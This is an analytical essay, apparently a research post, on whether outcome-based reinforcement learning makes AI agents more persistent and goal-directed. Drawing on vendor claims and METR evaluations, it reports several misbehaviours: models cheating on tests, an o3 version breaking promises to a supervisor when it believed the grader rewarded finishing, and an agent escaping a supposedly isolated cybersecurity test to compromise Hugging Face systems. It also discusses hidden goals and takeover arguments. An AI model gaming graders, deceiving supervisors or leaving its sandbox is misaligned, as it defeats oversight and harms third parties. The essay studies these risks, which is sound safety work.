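A more capable agent may also finish sooner. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5 could work on its own for longer than any earlier Claude model, and in the next paragraph reported that the model had done months of engineering work at Stripe in days. Both may be true, but if longer runs and faster results both count as progress, a developer can cite almost any running time as evidence of it.

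Developers also choose which runs to announce. Suppose a developer gives an agent 50 very long tasks, and the agent has a 5% chance of completing each. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

An agent with a 50% chance of success on each task would almost certainly produce at least one success too. A poor agent is therefore nearly as likely as a good one to provide an impressive example. The number of failures would distinguish them, but announcements like these leave it out.

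Customers' later remarks suggest that long unattended runs were not routine in 2025. Anthropic's announcement of Sonnet 4.5 included a statement that the model tested its own code well, which let Devin, Cognition's AI software engineer, run for longer. Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, has tested nearly every Claude model in Devin. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reported that Fable 5 was the first he would trust to run overnight, which is much shorter than 30 hours. Its story about the Japanese company Rakuten similarly describes how there had always been limits to how long an agent could work before a person had to check the results. Anthropic had an interest in making its newest model look better than the older ones, but these remarks are about trust, which depends on how often an agent fails.

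The eight-day operating system is better evidence than a number of hours, because it is a finished product that people can run and inspect. But if 1,000 sub-agents worked throughout, their combined working time was about 22 years. Each sub-agent could have done a small job and stopped, while only the lead agent, with whatever notes and files it kept, had to stay on course for all eight days. The software that lets one agent direct a thousand others presumably contributed a lot.

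### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and METR's test

OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the most informative commercial claim because OpenAI named a kind of training and METR then tested the model.

In compaction, a model nearing the limit of its context window (the amount of text it can read at once) summarises its work and continues from the summary. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as OpenAI's first "natively trained" to work across several windows using compaction, and says it stays coherent over millions of tokens in one task. OpenAI also reports seeing the model work for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations, fixing failed tests until it succeeded. The Decoder notes that OpenAI gave no details of those tasks.

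The training itself is plausible. In the talk *Scaling to Long Horizons* (2026), Taylor and Taylor, two leaders of the AI company General Reasoning, explain that reinforcement learning can teach a model to write good summaries while it learns the task. OpenAI did not say how much of its own training worked this way. Its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists only the broad areas in which the underlying model practised agentic tasks, such as software engineering, medicine and computer use.

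OpenAI published no comparison with and without the compaction training. It compared the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex.

| Test | GPT-5.1-Codex, high reasoning effort | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, extra high effort |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.7% | 77.9% |
| SWE-Lancer | 66.3% | 79.9% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 52.8% | 58.1% |

The new model had an updated underlying reasoning model, the new training and a higher reasoning setting, so the scores don't show what the new training added. OpenAI did report one comparison with both models at the medium setting, in which the new model did better on SWE-bench Verified than the old one with 30% fewer reasoning tokens. This is evidence that the model improved, but not that it works better across context windows. Fixing a bug of the kind in that test takes tens of interactions, according to Wang and colleagues, which would probably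 fit in a single window.

METR tested the model in November 2025 and estimated its 50% time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The 80% horizon rose from 26 minutes to about 30. METR called the result on trend because it fell between the values expected from doubling times of 7 months and 4 months. The gain over GPT-5 is about a quarter of a doubling in three and a half months, which is slower than either trend, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

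METR's result does not refute the claim that the model worked for more than 24 hours. The two horizons imply a steepness b of about 0.82 in METR's formula. If the curve holds for longer tasks, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person 24 hours is

1 / (1 + (1,440/162)^0.82) ≈ 14%

If OpenAI had tried ten different tasks of that length, it would have had a nearly 80% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's and METR's descriptions of the model could therefore both be accurate.

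The result is evidence against a large jump in ability. If the new training had quadrupled GPT-5's horizon, the model would have reached about 9 hours, well above METR's interval. A doubling, to about 4.5 hours, is within the interval, but it is less likely than the interval's width suggests, because METR tested both models on much the same tasks and most of the error affects them in the same direction.

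METR also checked whether its scoring had been too harsh. It had counted 14 runs as failures because the model cheated. Counting them as successes would raise the estimate to about 3 hours 50 minutes. Removing seven faulty tasks as well would raise it to about 5 hours 15 minutes. Even the higher figure is less than a quarter of 24 hours.

The test is weaker evidence about compaction itself, since METR's main results came from its own scaffold. METR also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple one with automatic compaction. Both seemed to do worse, and the estimated horizon with Codex was below an hour. But METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks, and suspected that Codex was designed for a different way of working. A later METR comparison using GPT-5 found no significant difference between Codex and METR's own scaffold. OpenAI recommends the model only for programming in Codex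 or similar environments, so METR's main setup may have missed some of what the model had learned.

Compaction should matter most on tasks too long for one context window, and METR had few of those. It gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, but the gain beyond 5 million was modest. METR also tested the model on two projects, a program for planning stargazing and a text adventure game, and thought each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. The model failed all five attempts at each, as GPT-5 had, though one attempt at the stargazing program got notably further than GPT-5. Three of the five attempts at each project used an early version of the model.

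By the same formula, the model would have about a 16% chance of success on a 20-hour task, so ten independent attempts would all fail about one time in six. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, which makes ten failures even more likely. The projects therefore rule out reliable success on work of this length, but not a moderate improvement.

OpenAI apparently did not dispute METR's conclusion. It told METR that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting the core results, and that the measured capabilities fitted trends based on the growth of "effective training compute". METR did not verify these statements, but they are still informative because OpenAI knew what training and computing power had gone into the model, while METR had to rely on what OpenAI told it. However, effective compute can combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and better methods, so reinforcement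 learning could still have produced most of the gains. OpenAI also had mixed incentives, because it wanted customers to think the model was a major advance, but a modest advance would be more reassuring in METR's risk assessment.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's report. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

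### Alibaba's training on attempts that last hours

Alibaba has published both claims about Qwen3.8-Max's abilities and details of its training. Alibaba (2026) announced the model in August as having advanced abilities on long tasks. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* reports that the model built software and ran a simulated online shop in testing, and that the comparison with leading Western models relied on Alibaba's internal benchmarks. In September, Wang and colleagues published QwenGyre, the system they had used to train the 2.4-trillion-parameter model on task attempts that last hours.

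The model practised building whole code repositories from written specifications. At each training step it made 16 attempts at each of 32 tasks, the same numbers DeepSeek used for R1. The 48 steps produced about 24,600 attempts, roughly 0.5% of DeepSeek's total, but each attempt used around 700,000 tokens. The run took 75 hours on 192 computing nodes.

The score on the repository test rose by 6 points. Every attempt ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, so a change of scaffold can't explain the gain. A larger pretraining run can't explain it either. The result comes much closer to comparing performance with and without the training than anything in OpenAI's or Anthropic's announcements. Two other ways of scheduling the work produced similar scores during training, so the improvement was probably not a fluke of one run.

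The gain is still hard to interpret. The test used the same kind of tasks as the practice, and a better score could come from writing better code as well as from staying on course. The model may also have learned to work longer on each task, which would mix the effect of training with that of inference compute. The starting model was already Alibaba's flagship, so the 6 points measure what some extra training added, not the total effect of outcome training, and a longer run might have added much more.

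Wang and colleagues train the model in Claude Code, a harness people use in practice, because otherwise it would be trained in a different environment from the one it works in. This may make the agent more useful, but some of what it learns could be how to use Claude Code. Testing the model in a plain loop before and after the 48 training steps would show how much of the gain remains without that harness.

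Their paper also has some evidence on training across context windows. In Claude Code, a long attempt splits into several histories, because the software summarises old work and hands jobs to sub-agents. The researchers trained a smaller model, with 122 billion parameters, on either one main history from each attempt or up to five. Training on one produced lower scores and less stable updates, while training on up to five did about as well as training on all of them. But the extra histories also contain more text to learn from, so the result doesn't show that practice at summarising caused the improvement. The experiment by Luo and colleagues tests this more directly. Their small model gained about 30 points when it learned to compress its history.

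Even Alibaba had difficulty using very long attempts. For 61% of the flagship model's tasks, the slowest of the 16 attempts took at least four hours. The researchers discarded any attempt that ran out of its overall time before it had a valid score. The training therefore tends to lose the longest attempts, which are the most relevant to sustained work.

Alibaba has commercial motives as well, but the paper mainly promotes the training system's speed, which was up to 1.85 times as fast as the alternatives. The researchers needed the scores mostly to show that the extra speed did no harm, so they had less reason to pick a flattering example. Outsiders can't repeat the training exactly, because Alibaba built the practice tasks internally. But they can study the model, because Alibaba's Qwen team has released its weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

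### What developers know and outsiders don't

Developers have probably run many of the comparisons that would show whether reinforcement learning caused the gains in coherence. A company that trains a model in stages can test it before and after each one, with the same scaffold and token limit. Its researchers' belief that reinforcement learning made agents coherent therefore deserves more weight than a user's, even if the researchers can't publish their reasons.

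Developers' spending also supports the view that this training works. Running 192 nodes for three days to train a model on one kind of task makes sense only if the developer expects a worthwhile gain. But a developer would pay for steady gains as readily as for a sudden one, so the spending has little bearing on whether the training caused a sudden gain.

Companies with a training method that works have reason not to publish a careful comparison, because it would show competitors which training tasks are worth copying. A figure like "30 hours" attracts customers and reveals almost nothing about the method. The lack of published comparisons is therefore only weak evidence that the effect is small.

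Companies also leave disappointing results unpublished. In 2023, Ross Taylor and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 2, the company's open model, with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems whose answers software could check. The method resembled the one DeepSeek later used for R1. According to Taylor, the model beat GPT-4 on a mathematics test but did not learn to go back and correct its reasoning, and did not benefit from thinking for longer. Meta never published the work.

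Ross Taylor attributes DeepSeek's later success to a better base model, more computing power for reinforcement learning and a larger context window. Llama 2's context window held only 4,096 tokens, a sixteenth of the maximum length of R1's answers by the end of its training. This is one researcher's explanation after the fact, and nobody varied the three factors separately. But it fits the argument that outcome training can teach a model to repair its mistakes only if the base model is strong enough. Anyone who judged the method in 2024 and 2025 by o1 and R1 alone would have overestimated how reliably it teaches this skill.

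## Whether the gain is in goal pursuit or in checkable tasks

Arguments about dangerous AI usually assume an agent that can pursue a goal through many kinds of work, including work that nobody can score. So far, agents have improved most on tasks that software can check, and their judgment is still much weaker than their coding. Outcome training has probably made them more persistent in assigned tasks. In one OpenAI training run, it also made the model more inclined to do whatever it believed its grader would reward. There is much less evidence that this training gives models lasting goals of their own.

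### Work that depends on judgment

For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested models on parts of AI research that depend on judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

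Models are improving at this work, though. METR rated last year's models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A design can presumably be rated above the bar without being useful to METR's staff. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish, so it is unclear whether judgment is improving more slowly than programming or just started from a lower level.

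The results fit the prediction that outcome training helps most where software can check the work, but they are weak evidence about coherence. An agent could spend a day designing a test without losing track of its goal and still choose an unimportant question.

Even in programming, work can pass its checks without being much use. METR's *Research Update* (2025) evaluated early-2025 agents on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agents' code often worked but was hard to use without changes, because it lacked adequate tests or was badly formatted or written. If a reward depends only on whether the program works, it does little to teach a model to write adequate tests or clean, well-formatted code.

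But some dangerous work is easy to check. An agent trying to break into a computer finds out quickly whether it has succeeded, so it can correct itself much as it would when fixing a bug. An agent trying to gain influence over a government might wait months for feedback, and then be unable to tell which of its actions had helped. If coherence improves only on checkable tasks, that is therefore more reassuring about political schemes than about cyberattacks.

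### OpenAI's figures for its own agents

OpenAI's researchers give their agents messier tasks than METR's original ones. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that agents complete, without human intervention, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

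If agents failed mainly by losing track of their work, success should fall steeply as tasks get longer. If an agent had the same chance of going off course in every hour, doubling the length of a task would square its success rate. For October, the rate would fall from 46% to 21%, but OpenAI estimates 35%.

The kind of task seems to affect success more than its length does. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The gap is 54 percentage points, compared with 11 between the two lengths of task. Losing track over time is therefore probably not the main reason these agents fail. But researchers may delegate a long task only when they think it suits an agent, which would make length seem less important than it is.

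The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said OpenAI's Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, so agents may be starting to contribute ideas as well as labour.

### Why horizons at work look so short

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate the length of tasks agents can do in real work. Naam used models' scores on the Epoch index to estimate their time horizons on METR's chart, then compared these estimates with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

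Naam's estimate for the best models available on 1 September was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

METR's formula gives a similar result when applied to OpenAI's published success rates. The table uses typical task lengths of 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes for the two groups.

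| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than on METR's recent chart but faster than the old 7-month trend. The 80% horizon barely grew. Naam's conclusion that progress is slow therefore depends heavily on using 80% success, and the 80% horizon in this calculation is far shorter than the tasks OpenAI reported on.

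Critics have replied to Naam that some tasks may be impossible. Suppose 15% of the tasks need permission or information that only the researcher can give. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the remaining ones. With b = 1 in METR's formula, its 80% horizon would be a quarter as long as if every task were possible, while its 50% horizon would be only 30% shorter. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could succeed at no more than 80% of all tasks.

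But impossible tasks can't explain most of the gap at 50% success. By METR's measure, GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take people about a working week, roughly 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes implied by OpenAI's figures.

A better reply is that METR and OpenAI probably base their task lengths on different people. OpenAI's figures are based on estimates of how long the work would take humans, presumably researchers who know the code. METR's figures are closer to the times of competent newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in METR's small comparison. At that ratio, a task listed at 2 hours 13 minutes by OpenAI would be 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, which could explain most or all of the gap.

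Naam is still right that employers can't assume an agent with a horizon of a working week can take over a week of an experienced employee's work. But the gap between agent and employee is weak evidence that agents can't stay on course, because the employee's advantage may come mostly from knowing the project.

Naam's data also leave out Anthropic, which Naam criticises for publishing less than OpenAI. The Rundown AI reports that, by Anthropic's measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it completes most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings and isn't comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

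### How consistent the errors are

A dangerous agent would also have to pursue the same goal consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether models that fail a task repeatedly tend to fail in the same way. They reasoned that a model pursuing the wrong goal should make consistent errors, while the errors of a confused model should vary. They usually ran each model at least 30 times on each task and divided its error into two parts:

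error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much the results differ from run to run. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

Suppose ten tests check an agent's repair of the invoice program. For each test, the error is 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. The table shows the average over many attempts.

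| Agent | Tests passed | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same two tests | 80% | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test 20% of the time | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |
| Fails each test 5% of the time | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 95% |

The first two agents pass the same number of tests, but only the first has a consistent fault. It may always misread the invoice format, for example, while the second makes different mistakes each time.

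Hägele and colleagues used this kind of calculation for bugs in real software, and a related one for multiple-choice questions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern also held among attempts at the same task. Attempts with more actions than usual scored about as well as the others, but their errors were less consistent.

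As the Qwen3 models got larger, error-incoherence fell on easy questions but tended to rise on the hardest ones, although the upward trend was noisy. Raising the reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues attribute this reduction to better backtracking and error correction.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, so the models learned the goal faster than they learned to move steadily towards it. Like pretrained language models, they learned by imitation and had no practice at recovering from their own mistakes. The result therefore fits the view that larger pretraining improves models' grasp of a goal faster than their ability to pursue it steadily, and that outcome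 training could close this gap. But Hägele and colleagues did not test whether it does, because they did not compare models before and after outcome training.

They predict that advanced AI will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, and will be less likely to pursue an unintended goal consistently. There are several reasons to doubt that their results support this prediction.

Error-incoherence can rise when a model improves. If an agent passes a test with probability q, its average error is 1 − q and its variance is q(1 − q), so the share of error that comes from variance is q. The third agent in the table is more reliable than the second but has a higher error-incoherence. This could explain some of the rise in larger models, but it poorly explains the effect of longer attempts, since those scored about the same as shorter ones.

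Different failures can also come from the same goal. A burglar who fails to get in through a window one night and a door the next wanted the same thing both times. Error-incoherence measures variation in results, which can come from differences in method or luck as well as differences in goals.

The tasks also had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues think the models' training objectives matched them well. They acknowledge that if a training objective is badly specified, consistent error could come to dominate as models become more capable. Many safety researchers worry most about this case. The commercial models they tested came out in the first half of 2025, when the longest horizons METR had measured were under two hours.

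### What reinforcement learning teaches models to aim for

If outcome training makes agents more persistent, it matters what else they learn from it. A model that pursues what its developers intend and one that pursues a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to distinguish them.

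The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other set reverses the two preferences. Both copies then do a programming task that they can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The more each copy's behaviour follows its beliefs about the grader, the more reward-seeking the model is.

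They applied the method to versions of o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

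The late version's honesty depended on what it thought the grader wanted, and it often made this explicit in its written reasoning. When it believed that honesty would be rewarded, it kept its promise 91% of the time, so reinforcement learning had not simply made the model dishonest.

Højmark and colleagues found the same trend in harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preferences more, on average, across 14 sets of programming tasks. The models' choices changed comparatively little over the run when the documents put two other parties in conflict, with no grader involved. This makes it unlikely that the later versions were just more easily influenced by any document they trained on.

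The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, however, and the table compares only two versions. Both were intermediate versions without the safety training that developers normally add before release. Højmark and colleagues expect that this training may not remove the tendency, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader can score as well as one that shares its developers' intentions.

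The effect may also be specific to some kinds of training. In December, vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, but the effect did not appear. Olmo 3 probably had much less training than o3 and was less capable, so both results could be right. But the evidence that outcome training increases reward-seeking comes largely from one training run at one company.

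### How an unrewarded trait can spread

Outcome training can spread any trait that tends to accompany success, just as it spreads the habit of running tests without rewarding it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. In its simplest form,

change in a trait's average = covariance(trait, reward) / average reward

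Suppose that in 25% of its attempts, an agent thinks about how its work will be graded. It succeeds in 40% of those attempts and 20% of the others, for an overall success rate of 25%. The covariance between thinking about the grader and reward is 0.25 × 0.75 × (0.40 − 0.20), or 0.0375, and dividing it by the average reward of 0.25 gives 0.15. If the next round copied earlier attempts in proportion to their reward, the share of attempts that include thinking about the grader would rise by that amount, from 25% to 40%. Real training shifts the share in the same direction, but in smaller steps.

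*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows this in a toy model trained with GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, not on the trait. The trait became more common when it correlated positively with that quality and less common when it correlated negatively. A trait that no action displayed could not spread, however useful it would have been.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, with the same total computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

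For example, a developer might have enough computing power for 100,000 attempts, split evenly among the training environments. A trick that works in only one environment can be rewarded in up to 10,000 attempts if there are 10 environments, but in only 100 if there are 1,000. A strategy that works in every environment can be rewarded in all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

Like seeking reward, checking one's work and trying to do what the user asked help on almost every task. Varied training should therefore strengthen coherence along with whatever general aim produces the highest scores. Seeking reward has an advantage over good intentions only where graders reward something the developers did not want, such as code that passes the tests by cheating, so careful grading is important. In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues found that a model trained to cheat on tests became much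 more reward-seeking in general. The average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

### From trained persistence to risk

These findings are part of an argument that outcome training could make AI more dangerous:

1. Outcome training makes a model more persistent, so that it keeps working towards a result and repairs its errors.
2. This persistence serves whatever the model is pursuing, whether or not its developers intended it.
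3. The same training helps to determine what the model pursues, and can move it away from what its developers intended.
4. More outcome training could therefore produce agents that are both better at pursuing goals and more likely to pursue unintended ones.

The experiments with chained problems and with Tencent's T1 are good evidence that the training adds persistence. It is less clear that this persistence would help with every kind of goal. The habit of testing and repairing should help less with plans whose results are slow or ambiguous than with a break-in. A hidden goal would be harder still, because the agent would have to pursue it while appearing to do its assigned task. Long jobs also involve more text than a model can read at once, so the agent would need to record the hidden goal in notes that people can read, or arrive at it again in each session. A model that always pursues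 a high score could arrive at the same goal each time without notes.

The o3 experiment directly supports the claim that training can change what a model pursues, but the failed replication makes it uncertain how widely this applies. Reward-seeking is also an unusual unintended goal. Højmark and colleagues treat it as dependent on context, so a model may reason about graders in programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Developers keep some influence over a reward-seeking model as long as they control the grader. The model's behaviour is hardest to predict when it believes it is not being graded.

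### Set tasks and standing goals

The most natural reply to the argument is that persisting at an assigned task is different from having a standing goal, which an agent keeps from task to task and pursues without being asked. In outcome training, the reward usually depends on a single episode, so a model gains nothing by doing worse in one episode to achieve something later. There is therefore no obvious reason for this training to produce plans that extend beyond the task.

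Developers' descriptions of their agents fit this reply. OpenAI announced in September, in an earlier report also called *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Time horizons can't show whether a model has standing goals, because METR's tasks supply the goal. The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* points out that people are the only existing example of decent agents, and questions whether horizon length helps to describe how their agency varies. A company founder and someone who completes a series of long assignments may be equally persistent, but the founder also chose what to work on, which METR doesn't test.

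There is little direct evidence, and it is mixed. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it answered differently almost every time. This is some evidence that the model had no stable wish to keep running, though its answers may not predict what it would do during a long task. Højmark and colleagues did find a consistent tendency across many tasks, but their method can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding further training. Only the second kind of model would have the hidden standing goal that many arguments about AI takeover assume.

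However, an agent can cause harm without a standing goal. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 an OpenAI agent left a supposedly isolated cybersecurity test and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. People had set the test, and OpenAI had deliberately relaxed some of its usual restrictions. The agent's persistence made it more dangerous because it applied to the methods as well as the goal.

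The difference between set tasks and standing goals also shrinks as tasks get longer. An agent that spends eight days building an operating system has to keep the same goal through many sessions, and one told to run a department indefinitely would have been given a standing goal. Developers may also start to reward agents for looking beyond the current task, as Froger and colleagues did on a small scale by training on sequences of tasks. Such training can make agents more reliable, but it could also favor agents that accept a worse result now for a better one later.
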